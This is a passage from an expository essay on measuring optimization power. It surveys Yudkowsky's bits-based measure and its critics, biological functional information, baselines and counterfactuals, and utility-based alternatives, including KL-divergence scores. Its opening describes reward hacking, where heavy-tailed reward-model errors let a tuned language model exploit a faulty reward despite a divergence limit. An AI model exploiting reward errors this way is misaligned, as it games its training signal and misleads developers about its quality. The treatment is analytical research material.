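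A limit on divergence can fail even when the divergence is known exactly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work showing that such a limit may not prevent the exploitation of a faulty reward model if the model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose a worthless answer has a baseline probability of 2<sup>−100</sup> and a mistaken reward of one million. Increasing its probability to one in a thousand adds only about 0.09 bits of divergence but raises the average predicted reward by a thousand.

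How large the budget should be depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a divergence budget of *K* nats and *M* comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most

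$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term explains the square root in the earlier curves: the best of *N* bell-curve draws lies about σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean, and ln *N* is roughly the divergence. The second term is there because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. Nothing is known about the others, so the system can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. In this model, doubling the number of comparisons justifies about one more bit of divergence.

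They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and found the best gold score that any *N* could reach. This peak grew with the square root of ln *M*, as predicted, and the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Growth in proportion to *M* or its square root is clearly inconsistent with the data. The evidence for √(ln *M*) over plain ln *M* is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, the two fits explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels plain ln *M* fit slightly better.

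Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential function of its predicted reward. Tilting is the ideal solution to maximizing reward with a penalty on divergence, and reinforcement learning approximates it. Tilting gave almost the same results as best-of-*N*, which suggests that the extra divergence in the 2022 experiments came from how reinforcement learning changes a model in practice.

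### Functional information

Biologists arrived at the same count independently. Jack Szostak introduced *functional information* in 2003 to describe molecules such as RNA by what they do. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, with Szostak among the authors, define it as

$$I(E_x)=-\log_2F(E_x),$$

where *E<sub>x</sub>* is how well a configuration performs a function *x*, and *F*(*E<sub>x</sub>*) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least as well. This is optimization power with a uniform baseline and with the degree of function as the preference ordering.

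Their first example is a ten-letter message that must bring the fire department to a burning house on the corner of Main and Maple Streets. "FIREONMAIN" would work, and so would some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26<sup>10</sup> possible strings would work, which makes the functional information about 37 bits.

Optimization can be measured experimentally in RNA. Researchers fill a test tube with up to 10<sup>16</sup> random strands, keep those that stick to a target molecule, copy them with mutations, and repeat. By the harmonic formula, the best of 10<sup>16</sup> random strands should score about 54 bits. A strand 100 units long could in principle score 200 bits, so later rounds have ample room to improve on the first. In a 2004 study of strands that bind GTP, a small molecule present in all cells, Szostak's group found that binding ten times more strongly takes about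 10 more bits, which means that such strands are about a thousand times rarer.

Hazen and colleagues also generated ten million random programs, each 300 instructions long, in a simulated world called Avida and counted how often each performed a particular logical operation. Every time they repeated the experiment, the number of bits jumped between 48 and 49 executions and again between 58 and 59, instead of rising smoothly with performance. They suggest that the programs fall into distinct families of solutions, each with its own maximum performance, so far fewer programs qualify once the required performance exceeds a family's maximum. A sample of ten million can't give an estimate above 23.3 bits, because its best program counts as one in ten million even if programs that good are really far rarer.

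### A proposed law and its critics

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues propose as a law of nature that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply this to living things, minerals, and stars, which build heavier elements out of lighter ones. For stars and minerals, the function may be just persistence.

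Part of the proposal is almost true by definition. If selection keeps whatever performs a fixed function best, the fraction of configurations that do at least as well must shrink. Even blind trial and error that keeps only the best result so far gains about one bit each time the number of trials doubles. The more substantial claim is that the increase continues because new components keep enlarging the space of possibilities and the selection criteria keep changing.

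That claim is hard to test. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently calculate functional information for most complex systems, because that requires knowing how well every possible configuration would work. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), the astrobiologist Sara Walker objects that the law can't be tested objectively. Hazen replies that astronomers can't calculate the motions of the asteroid belt exactly either, yet can navigate spacecraft through it. The comparison is weak, since astronomers can check their approximations against where the asteroids actually are. The Avida experiment doesn't test the claim either. Quanta Magazine describes its programs as evolving, but the 2007 results come from random programs that underwent no selection.

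The physicist Sean Carroll thought the proposal fell short of what scientists normally call a law, as he said when introducing his interview with Wong, *Michael Wong on Information, Function, and the Origin of Life*, on Preposterous Universe. Biologists have been harsher. In *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, Root-Bernstein (2024) rejected the idea of such a drive altogether. In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, Lynch (2025) criticized physicists, chemists and geologists who announce new laws of evolution without knowing the existing theory, a description that fits much of Wong's team. Lynch calls the numerical indices they promote so flawed as to be "devoid of meaning", and says plenty of evidence contradicts the idea that natural selection relentlessly increases organisms' complexity.

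This last objection doesn't refute the formula, because functional information can rise while bodily complexity falls. A parasite that loses organs it no longer needs becomes simpler, but it may also become one of the few possible organisms that live so well inside their host. The objection is a reason not to treat a rise in functional information as a general trend toward complexity.

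## The baseline, or what would have happened without the optimizer

Functional information uses a baseline in which every possible configuration is equally likely. Yudkowsky did not settle on a single baseline. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts by counting outcomes, but it also describes the score as how surprised an observer would be by the result if no optimization process were present. Later writers have suggested baselines based on what follows from some default action, where the system began, or how simple each outcome is to describe.

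### Counting outcomes or weighting them by simplicity

Counting needs only a finite list of outcomes, but the score depends on which outcomes are listed. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one world in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number of worlds that break them in different ways. If there are 1,048,575 lawbreaking worlds and the ordering puts the lawful one first, a rock lying in a field scores 20 bits. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) gives the use of equal probabilities to represent complete ignorance as an example of an "unjustified hack". Counting also fails for an infinite list, such as a list of all computer programs, because each outcome's equal share of the probability would be zero.

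A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed using a *Solomonoff prior*, which weights each outcome by the computer programs that produce it. A program *n* bits long contributes 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so outcomes with short programs get most of the weight. The lawbreaking worlds no longer outweigh the lawful one, because every exception to the laws makes the program longer. The prior also limits how high an outcome can score. An outcome printed by a 100-bit program has a baseline probability of at least 2<sup>−100</sup>, so it can't score more than 100 bits. A string of ten million identical digits would score 9,999,999 bits if all strings were equally likely, but it loses nearly all of that score under this prior because a short program can print it.

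This baseline requires a choice of machine to run the programs. On a machine with a one-letter command for playing a certain song, that song is about as probable as a row of zeros. Hibbard (2008) showed that Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which also depends on a reference machine, is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. Nobody can compute the weights exactly, either. More basically, simple outcomes aren't necessarily likely. A perfect cube of pure iron takes few words to describe, but wind and water don't make such cubes, so this baseline gives too little credit to a smith who does.

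### Leaving the system out

A more literal approach is to remove the system, or have it take some default action, and see what happens. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* who defended the measure gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, tidying it counts as 11 bits of optimization.

But the score also depends on which other optimizers we remove. Suppose that without the robot, a cleaner would have tidied the room half the time. The summary in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power* measures how improbable success would be if *that process* were absent, so the robot scores only 1 bit. Yudkowsky's own wording removes all optimization processes, including the cleaner, which brings the score back to 11 bits. We can't take his wording literally, because natural selection and builders are also optimization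 processes, and without them the room wouldn't exist.

Daniel Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case in which removing the system gives a misleading answer. A fairly good Go player is trying to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he disappears or starts playing very badly. If Shin would win 99% of the time, the player's victory counts as only about 0.014 bits of optimization. That is a reasonable measure of how much difference he made, but a poor description of what he was doing. His presence even lowers his side's chance of winning, though he isn't trying to lose. Replacing his moves with random ones doesn't help, because Shin would step in then too. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used similar cases of someone standing by to argue about moral responsibility.

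### Tacos and buttons

Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that it is easy to get a taco in Berkeley and hard to get one in a desert. Suppose that someone who made no effort would end up with a taco half the time in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert. A person who wants a taco equally in both places, and gets one in each, scores 1 bit in Berkeley and 19.9 bits in the desert. The commenter found it odd that optimization power could depend largely on the environment.

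The score depends on the environment as well as the person. But the same commenter wanted picking up a nearby water bottle to count as less optimization than constructing one out of matter in thermodynamic equilibrium, and those cases also differ in their environments. Counting possible arrangements of matter doesn't capture this difference, because bottles are equally rare among them in both cases. The commenter considered assigning the arrangements unequal probabilities, but thought that finding the right ones was "the entire problem". To estimate how improbable a taco is in a desert, we already need to know much of what makes it hard to get.

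A solution can be called "one in a million" if finding something as good would take a million random tries. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong questioned this definition because it doesn't explain what a random try is. If the goal is to get a taco in the desert, a try could be a walk in a random direction, a random series of muscle movements or a random arrangement of nearby atoms. Randomly arranging atoms would produce a taco far less often than once in a million tries.

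In the commenter's other example, one button brings about the best possible world by your standards, and the button next to it gives you a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but if the best world is one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely worlds and half of them are at least as good as the one with the taco, pressing the first button scores 100 bits and pressing the second scores 1.

Most of this gap comes from counting every possible world. If the baseline is a person who presses one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores zero. The other 99 bits come from what the button does, so the credit for them belongs to whoever wired it up. The same change of baseline addresses the commenter's unease about a person who is perfectly happy watching television at home. Very few possible worlds have her doing this, so she scores high when all of them are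 counted. But if she would have been doing this anyway, she scores almost nothing.

### Worlds with and without the system

Removing the system raises a logical problem that Armstrong noticed in his own example of eight equally likely states. Each state describes how the whole world ends up, so its full description includes whether the system exists. This gives eight equally likely worlds without the system and another eight worlds that contain it. If the system always brings about X6, the other seven worlds that contain it are impossible. To score the system, we have to treat the X6 it achieves as the same outcome as the X6 that had a one-in-eight chance without it. The two are supposed to be the same "apart from the system", but Armstrong found it hard to say what that phrase means for a world like X0, which the system would never have allowed.

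He concluded that the measure needs some *coarse-graining*, which merges finely described outcomes into broader ones and ignores whether the system is present. This is easy for the robot, because we can record only whether the room is tidy. It is impossible if the preference ordering concerns the system itself. Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep existing. If the baseline removes the machine, every outcome that meets this goal has a probability of zero, so the machine gets an infinite score for continuing to exist.

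Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). One possible baseline for the trip to the airport is a driver who turns at random, but Demski points out that Yudkowsky's beliefs don't include such a driver, because he expects to arrive whichever way the car turns. To construct the baseline, Yudkowsky has to forget his friend's purpose but keep his beliefs about the streets, the car and the traffic. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", because we have to identify an agent before we can selectively forget it. If so, we could use the measure to check a suspected agent, but not to find one.

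Alex Altair, a researcher who has tried to develop Yudkowsky's measure into a general theory of optimization, replied that people often construct such baselines easily. If he climbs a hill expecting a forest and sees a grid of suburban houses, his earlier expectation is the baseline. To judge how competent a friend is, he imagines what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that people can do this but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version, especially one that doesn't rely on an agency detector.

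His objection matters a great deal to someone looking for an unknown agent inside a larger system, but little to someone comparing two chess programs, who knows where each program is and can substitute random moves. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, even if something disturbs it along the way. This avoids the difficulty because applying the definition doesn't require removing anything. Filan thinks it classifies his Go player correctly. Demski objects that it suits continuing goals, such as being president, better than goals with a date, such as becoming president in 2030.

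### Whose probabilities

If the baseline is an observer's beliefs, two observers can give the same event different scores. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair describes a rocket bringing samples back to Earth from an imaginary planet. An observer who knows nothing about the rocket might consider it equally likely to end up anywhere in a region of space containing both planets. One who knows how much energy the fuel will release can rule out many of these places, and one who also knows the launch point can rule out more. Each additional fact makes the safe landing less surprising. Similarly, it is surprising that space probes keep rolling to the same spot on a cloud-covered planet until the observer learns that they landed in a crater.

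In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that if you know everything, nothing will ever be an optimizer. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* gives the example of Elon Musk. Many people would call him a powerful optimizer, but a good enough predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded.

Altair replied that the score is calculated from what would happen without the optimizer, so learning how the optimizer works doesn't reduce it. For example, the tidying robot scores 11 bits because the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, not because anyone is unsure what the robot will do. If its owner becomes more certain that the room would otherwise stay untidy, and the chance falls to 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits.

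Baker was not satisfied, and compared the approach to explaining what an atom is by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair replied that the score measures optimization without defining it, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. He defines optimization as a system's state moving up an ordering. The commenter who brought up tacos still saw a difference, because length seems to belong to the object, while these probabilities seem to belong to the observer. Physics has a similar puzzle. If entropy is only our uncertainty, it seems to follow that ice cubes melt because we become less certain about them.

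The most demanding form of the objection is that the world goes only one way. Someone with complete information would know that the robot tidies the room, so the room without the robot would not be a real possibility. The robot's defender replied that this would count against using counterfactuals to define anything, and suggested a controlled experiment instead, recording what happens in the messy room with the robot, then setting up the room the same way and recording what happens without it.

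The experiment shows that the score isn't just a matter of opinion, but somebody still has to decide what "the same way" means. If we could restore the room down to the last atom, then, leaving aside quantum chance, every run without the robot would have the same outcome. The baseline probability of a tidy room would be either 0 or 1, so a tidy room would score either infinity or zero. The score can fall between these extremes only if something varies from one run to the next, such as the kind of mess or who happens to walk in. Once we specify what varies and how often, observers with different beliefs can measure the same frequency of tidy rooms. The score is then a fact about the robot under those conditions, much as a car's fuel consumption is a fact about the car on a particular test route.

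Another commenter argued that people who try to do without a baseline will end up using something equivalent and pretending it is objective. Altair hoped to avoid this with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and he regards this as a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. He suggested that a system is objectively being optimized if its complexity is falling, but said he was still working through the mathematics. However, complexity depends somewhat on the programming language, and it ignores the optimizer's goal. When someone proposed that powerful optimizers reduce entropy, a reader of *How to measure optimisation power* remarked that an optimizer could be trying to maximize it. Similarly, a card player who shuffles a new deck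 is deliberately increasing its complexity.

### Measuring from where the system started

Altair's introduction also offers a score that compares the system with its own past. *Relative optimization* is the score of the end state *y* minus the score of the starting state *x*:

$$\mathrm{OP}(y\mid x)=\mathrm{OP}(y)-\mathrm{OP}(x).$$

In the example of eight equally likely states, moving from X4 (1 bit) to X6 (2 bits) counts as 1 bit, moving back counts as −1 bit, and staying put counts as 0. Altair compares ordinary scores to voltage, which is meaningful only as a difference between two points. Subtracting the starting score also fits the view of a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, who felt that someone who turns $1,000 into $1 million deserves more credit than someone who already had $1 million and did nothing.

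Both scores subtracted in relative optimization still depend on baseline probabilities. The measure also counts changes that would have happened anyway and omits declines that were prevented. Altair therefore defines *counterfactual optimization* in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023). He takes a set of starting states, lets each one run for the same length of time, and averages their relative optimization. A trajectory's counterfactual optimization is its own relative optimization minus that average.

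Suppose four carts stand at X4 on a slope, and the preference ordering ranks positions by how close they are to the bottom. After a minute, three carts have rolled to X6, a gain of 1 bit each. The fourth, which has a motor, has reached X7, a gain of 2 bits. Subtracting the average gain of 1.25 bits gives the cart with the motor a counterfactual optimization of 0.75 bits and each of the others −0.25 bits. If no cart had a motor and all four rolled to X6, they would all score zero.

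The correction also works for a system that prevents a decline. If four rooms start at X6 and three decay to X4 while a robot keeps the fourth at X6, the robot's relative optimization is zero. But the average change is −0.75 bits, so its counterfactual optimization is 0.75 bits.

These numbers depend on which starting states we include in the average. The motorized cart's score rises from 0.75 bits to 1 if we leave that cart out, and falls to about 0.43 if we add three more like it. Altair allows the set to contain every possible starting state or just a sample, so we still choose a baseline when we decide which states to average over. He also planned to show that subtracting the average is equivalent to updating the baseline probabilities, but left this as a to-do item. In the cart example, the two methods give different numbers. If we take the carts' final positions as the new baseline,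 one cart in four reaches X7, so reaching it scores 2 bits instead of 0.75.

The toolbox also suggests a way to locate an optimizer, which would partly answer Demski. Altair's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. If a grid shows strong relative optimization, and changing a few cells before rerunning it makes the score collapse, the optimizer is probably located at least partly in those cells. This test can give false alarms, because the change might create a moving pattern that destroys the optimizer even though the changed cells were never part of it. It can also miss an optimizer that has a backup. If we removed Filan's Go player, Shin Jinseo would take over and the score would stay high.

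## Measures that count how much better

Every score so far depends on how outcomes rank, but not on how much better one is than another. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example in which the action with the higher score has the lower expected utility. Three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action secures the middle outcome. Another is a gamble that leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability. The middle outcome has a tail probability of 2/3, so securing it scores 0.58 bits, while the gamble scores 0.79 bits, the average of 0 and 1.58. The expected utility is 3 for securing the middle outcome and 2 for the gamble.

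If nothing is done and the baseline alone picks the outcome, the expected utility is about 2.33 and the average score is 0.72 bits. The gamble has a lower expected utility than this but a higher average score, and the reverse is true of securing the middle outcome.

This happens because averaging the bits treats them as utilities. Scores of 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits put the middle outcome 37% of the way from worst to best, but its real utility is 75% of the way there.

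### The rate at which expected utility rises

Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, had already imagined two optimizers that reach equally good outcomes with equal tail probabilities. Their optimization power is the same even if one of them could have reached outcomes of far higher utility, and so missed much more than the other, or could have ended up with far lower utility, and so avoided much more.

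Altair wanted a score that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, because he thought optimizers naturally use their gains to make further gains. The plain rate of change fails this second test, since a constant rate gives a straight line. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponential growth, but then a negative expected utility that is falling gets a positive score. He therefore divided by the absolute value:

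$$\mathrm{OP}=\frac{\frac{d}{dt}E(u)}{|E(u)|}.$$

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel adapt this to compare two distributions by dividing the gain over the baseline's expected utility by the absolute value of that expected utility. Securing the middle outcome then scores 2/7, or about 0.29. Adding 7 to all three utilities lowers the score to about 0.07 without changing the preferences. Subtracting 7/3 instead makes the baseline's expected utility zero, so the score is undefined.

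Altair admitted that the absolute value looked ad hoc but suggested that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which a system has no resources and can do nothing. This is a reason to give resources a zero, but it doesn't show where zero utility lies for someone choosing between holidays. One of his commenters also rejected the demand for exponential growth, arguing that expected utility should grow exponentially only if optimization power itself is growing.

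Another commenter proposed dividing by a standard deviation, which removes both arbitrary choices. A later version, in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, uses the standard deviation of utility under the baseline. By this measure, securing the middle outcome is an improvement of 0.39 standard deviations, and the gamble is a loss of 0.20. The commenter who suggested this version advised not measuring in bits if the measure is to depend on utilities.

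### Weighting the tail by utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep the bits. In place of the tail probability, its variant of Yudkowsky's score uses the share of baseline *expected utility* that comes from outcomes at least as good as *x*, with utility measured upward from the worst outcome *w*:

$$\mathrm{OP}_u(x)=-\log_2\frac{\sum_{y\succeq x}P(y)\,\big(u(y)-u(w)\big)}{\sum_{y}P(y)\,\big(u(y)-u(w)\big)}.$$

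Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't affect this score, but the variant does badly on the three outcomes. The best outcome contributes 4/7 of the baseline's expected utility and scores 0.81 bits. The worst contributes nothing, so the middle and best outcomes account for all of it, and the middle one scores zero however close it is to the best. The gamble scores 0.40 bits, which is still higher than the middle outcome. If the best outcome's utility rises from 4 to a million, reaching it scores almost nothing, because nearly all the baseline's expected utility already comes from it.

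The variant's scores also depend on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, with or without the system. The original three now lie 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004 above the worst. These weights are almost equal, so the scores become 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits, nearly the same as under Yudkowsky's measure, which the variant was supposed to improve. The added outcome raises the scores toward Yudkowsky's, which contradicts MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's claim that a terrible outcome of this kind can make the score arbitrarily low. They are still right to reject the variant, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

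### Utilities as description lengths

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, uses codes to convert utilities into bits. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". The best code for a given distribution describes an outcome of probability *q* in log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits. Wentworth chooses a code that would be efficient if good outcomes were common. For someone who wants a house, a finished house then has a shorter description than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

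Any utility function on a finite list of outcomes gives such a code. Let each outcome's target probability be proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility:

$$q(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y2^{u(y)}},\qquad \log_2\frac{1}{q(x)}=C-u(x).$$

The constant *C* is the same for every outcome, so each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing expected description length. In the three-outcome example, the target probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Securing the middle outcome gives a shorter description than the baseline, which averages 2.31 bits, or the gamble, which averages 2.64.

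The expected length is also the entropy of the achieved distribution plus its KL divergence from the target. Wentworth concludes that maximizing utility means making the world predictable and making it resemble a particular model. Both actions in the example diverge from the target by 1.64 bits, but the gamble's expected length is one bit longer because its result is uncertain. MacDermott pointed out in a comment that the neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the same construction to represent preferences.

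The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide a measure of optimization, because the number of bits saved depends on the scale of the utility function. Securing the middle outcome saves 0.67 bits compared with the baseline, which is the gain in expected utility. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the preferences unchanged but raises the saving to 1.33 bits. Wentworth notes that every utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for each scale.

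A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems have a scale, because they choose better options more often, though not always. If one option is worth one unit more than another and a system picks it twice as often, the system's behavior determines the size of the unit. But a system that always picks the best option behaves the same way at every scale.

### Six requirements and what follows from them

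After these attempts, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel set out what they wanted from a measure. Let *P* be the baseline distribution, let *Q* and *R* be two distributions that a system might achieve, and let *E<sub>Q</sub>*(*u*) be the expected utility under *Q*.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in the inputs make small changes in the score | OP is continuous in *P*, *Q* and *u* |
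| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | $\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,\alpha u)=\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,u)$ for $\alpha>0$ |
| Invariance under translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | $\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,u+\beta)=\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,u)$ |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action no better than the baseline on average scores zero | If $E_Q(u)=E_P(u)$, then $\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,u)=0$ |
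| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility means a higher score | If $E_Q(u)>E_R(u)$, then $\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,u)>\mathrm{OP}(P,R,u)$ |
| Convex-linearity | A mixture scores the average of its parts | $\mathrm{OP}(P,\lambda Q+(1-\lambda)R,u)=\lambda\,\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,u)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OP}(P,R,u)$ for $0\le\lambda\le1$ |

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". It should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly, just as the concept of information leads to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about probability directly. It also shouldn't depend on things like impossible outcomes.

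Yudkowsky's average score is invariant and convex-linear, but it fails the other three formal requirements. In the example, the baseline doesn't score zero and the gamble scores more than a better action, which are two of the failures. The score also fails the third requirement, continuity, at ties. If the worst outcome's utility rises gradually from 0 to 3, the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to zero.

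The main result is that a measure meets all six requirements if and only if it is the expectation of some rescaled version of the utility function, shifted so that the baseline scores zero. The proof starts by treating a distribution as a mixture of certain outcomes, so convex-linearity makes its score the average of their scores *f*(*x*). In the example, a lottery between the best and worst outcomes has higher expected utility than the middle outcome if the chance of the best is above 3/4, so it must score higher. If the chance is below 3/4, it must score lower. At exactly 3/4 the two scores must be equal, so *f*(middle) lies three quarters of the way from *f*(worst) to *f*(best), just as the middle outcome's utility lies three quarters of the way from the worst utility to the best.

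The same argument works for every outcome, so *f* is the utility function multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The constant has to give the baseline a score of zero. This leaves

$$\mathrm{OP}(P,Q,u)=c(P,u)\,\big[E_Q(u)-E_P(u)\big],\qquad c(P,u)>0.$$

Invariance requires *c* to halve when all the utilities double. Conversely, any measure of this form with a continuous *c* meets all six requirements.

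So the six requirements are consistent if we exclude people who are indifferent between all outcomes, even though *Optimisation Measures* has "Impossibility" in its subtitle. Dividing the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst utilities satisfies all six. The exclusion is necessary because total indifference must score zero, and dividing any utility function by larger and larger numbers brings it as close as we like to total indifference. Scaling can't change the score, so continuity would force every score to be zero.

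The seventh requirement is the one that conflicts with the other six. Since *c* doesn't depend on the achieved distribution, every measure that meets those six ranks actions exactly as expected utility does, and only the unit is open to choice. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call this "moderately strong evidence" that no such measure can be interesting, but it isn't a proof. One possible unit is the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which ignores impossible outcomes and works as long as the baseline leaves some uncertainty. Dividing by it also shows whether a gain is large compared with ordinary luck, which expected utility alone doesn't show.

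Even a perfectly invariant score would be hard to compare between goals. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two machines that differ only in their goals, one easy and one impossible. Either they score the same although only one succeeds, or they score differently although neither is more capable. According to the reply, the machine with the easy goal would probably score higher, which might be unfair, but that is no reason to let a score depend on the units of utility.

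### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts from some measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever the goal. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. *Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence for the disturbance:

$$\mathrm{OP}^{+}(P,Q,u)=\min_{R:\,E_R(u)\ge E_Q(u)}D(P\,\|\,R).$$

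In the three-outcome example, the least disturbing way to reach an expected utility of 3 is to move half of the worst outcome's probability to the best, which gives probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This is a disturbance of 0.14 bits, so securing the middle outcome scores 0.14. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call any disturbance beyond the minimum "wasted motion".

This formula gives zero if an action lowers expected utility, so they subtract a second term, the least disturbance that would bring the achieved distribution back up to the baseline's expected utility. With this term, the gamble scores −0.02 bits. The second term treats the loss as accidental damage. For deliberate harm, they suggest using the least disturbance that would make things even worse.

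The table compares the measures on the example. The entries have different units, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Measure | Middle outcome | Gamble | Formal requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's average score | 0.58 | 0.79 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Utility-weighted tail | 0 | 0.40 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Altair's relative gain | 0.29 | −0.14 | Translation |
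| Wentworth's bits saved | 0.67 | −0.33 | Scaling |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.39 | −0.20 | None, if utility varies under the baseline |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 0.14 | −0.02 | Convex-linearity |

With only two outcomes, success and failure, there is just one way to reach a given expected utility, so the least disturbance is the whole disturbance. Suppose success has a probability of 1/4 under the baseline and a system raises it to 3/4. The score is

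$$\tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{3/4}+\tfrac34\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/4}=\tfrac12\log_2 3\approx0.79\ \text{bits}.$$

Reversing the order of the two distributions happens to give the same number here, but at other probabilities the order matters:

| Achieved chance of success | Baseline first, *D*(*P*‖*R*) | Baseline second, *D*(*R*‖*P*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 3/4 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
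| 99% | 4.18 | 1.90 |
| 100% | Infinite | 2 |

The table also shows that convex-linearity fails. A success rate of 1/2 is halfway between 1/4 and 3/4, but its score is much less than half of 0.79 bits in either order.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel put the baseline first, which makes the divergence infinite whenever the new distribution rules out something the baseline allows. A system that raises the chance of success from 99% to 100% therefore gets an infinite score, while in the reverse order it gets about 0.01 bits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on tuning language models, explains that the reverse order heavily penalizes a new model for giving high probability to outputs that were unlikely under the original model, while the other order penalizes it for no longer giving high probability to outputs that were likely.

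Putting the baseline first also makes the score depend on impossible outcomes. Suppose the two-outcome case, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0, also includes a jackpot with a utility of one million and a baseline probability of zero. A one-in-two-million chance of the jackpot adds as much expected utility as raising the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. Giving the jackpot that chance takes less than a millionth of a bit, so the system's score falls from 0.79 to nearly zero because of something that can't happen. This is weird by the standard that *Optimisation Measures* applies to the utility-weighted tail.

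In the reverse order, making an impossible outcome possible takes infinitely many bits, so the jackpot has no effect. But if the jackpot's baseline probability is 2<sup>−100</sup> instead of zero, the reversed score also collapses, to about 0.00004 bits. Heavy-tailed rewards make a limit on divergence ineffective in the same way, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) recommends bounded or light-tailed rewards for language models.

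The reverse order has an older use in decision theory. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes a decision-maker who weighs expected utility against the information processing needed to decide. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) measures this processing as the divergence of the final distribution over decisions from the initial one. The best such decision-makers reach a given expected utility with the least processing, and that minimum is Garrabrant's score with the order reversed.

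### From Garrabrant's measure back to Yudkowsky's

The reversed order also gives the original measure if we strengthen Garrabrant's condition, which only requires the result to be at least as good *on average*. If we instead require every possible outcome to be at least as good as *x*, the least divergence that achieves this is exactly Yudkowsky's score for *x*. *Optimisation Measures* doesn't include this result, but it can be proved in a few lines.

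Let *A* be the set of outcomes at least as good as *x*, and let *R* be any distribution that lies entirely within *A*. Write *P*(· | *A*) for the baseline confined to *A*. Inside *A*, each baseline probability *P*(*y*) equals *P*(*A*) times *P*(*y* | *A*), so

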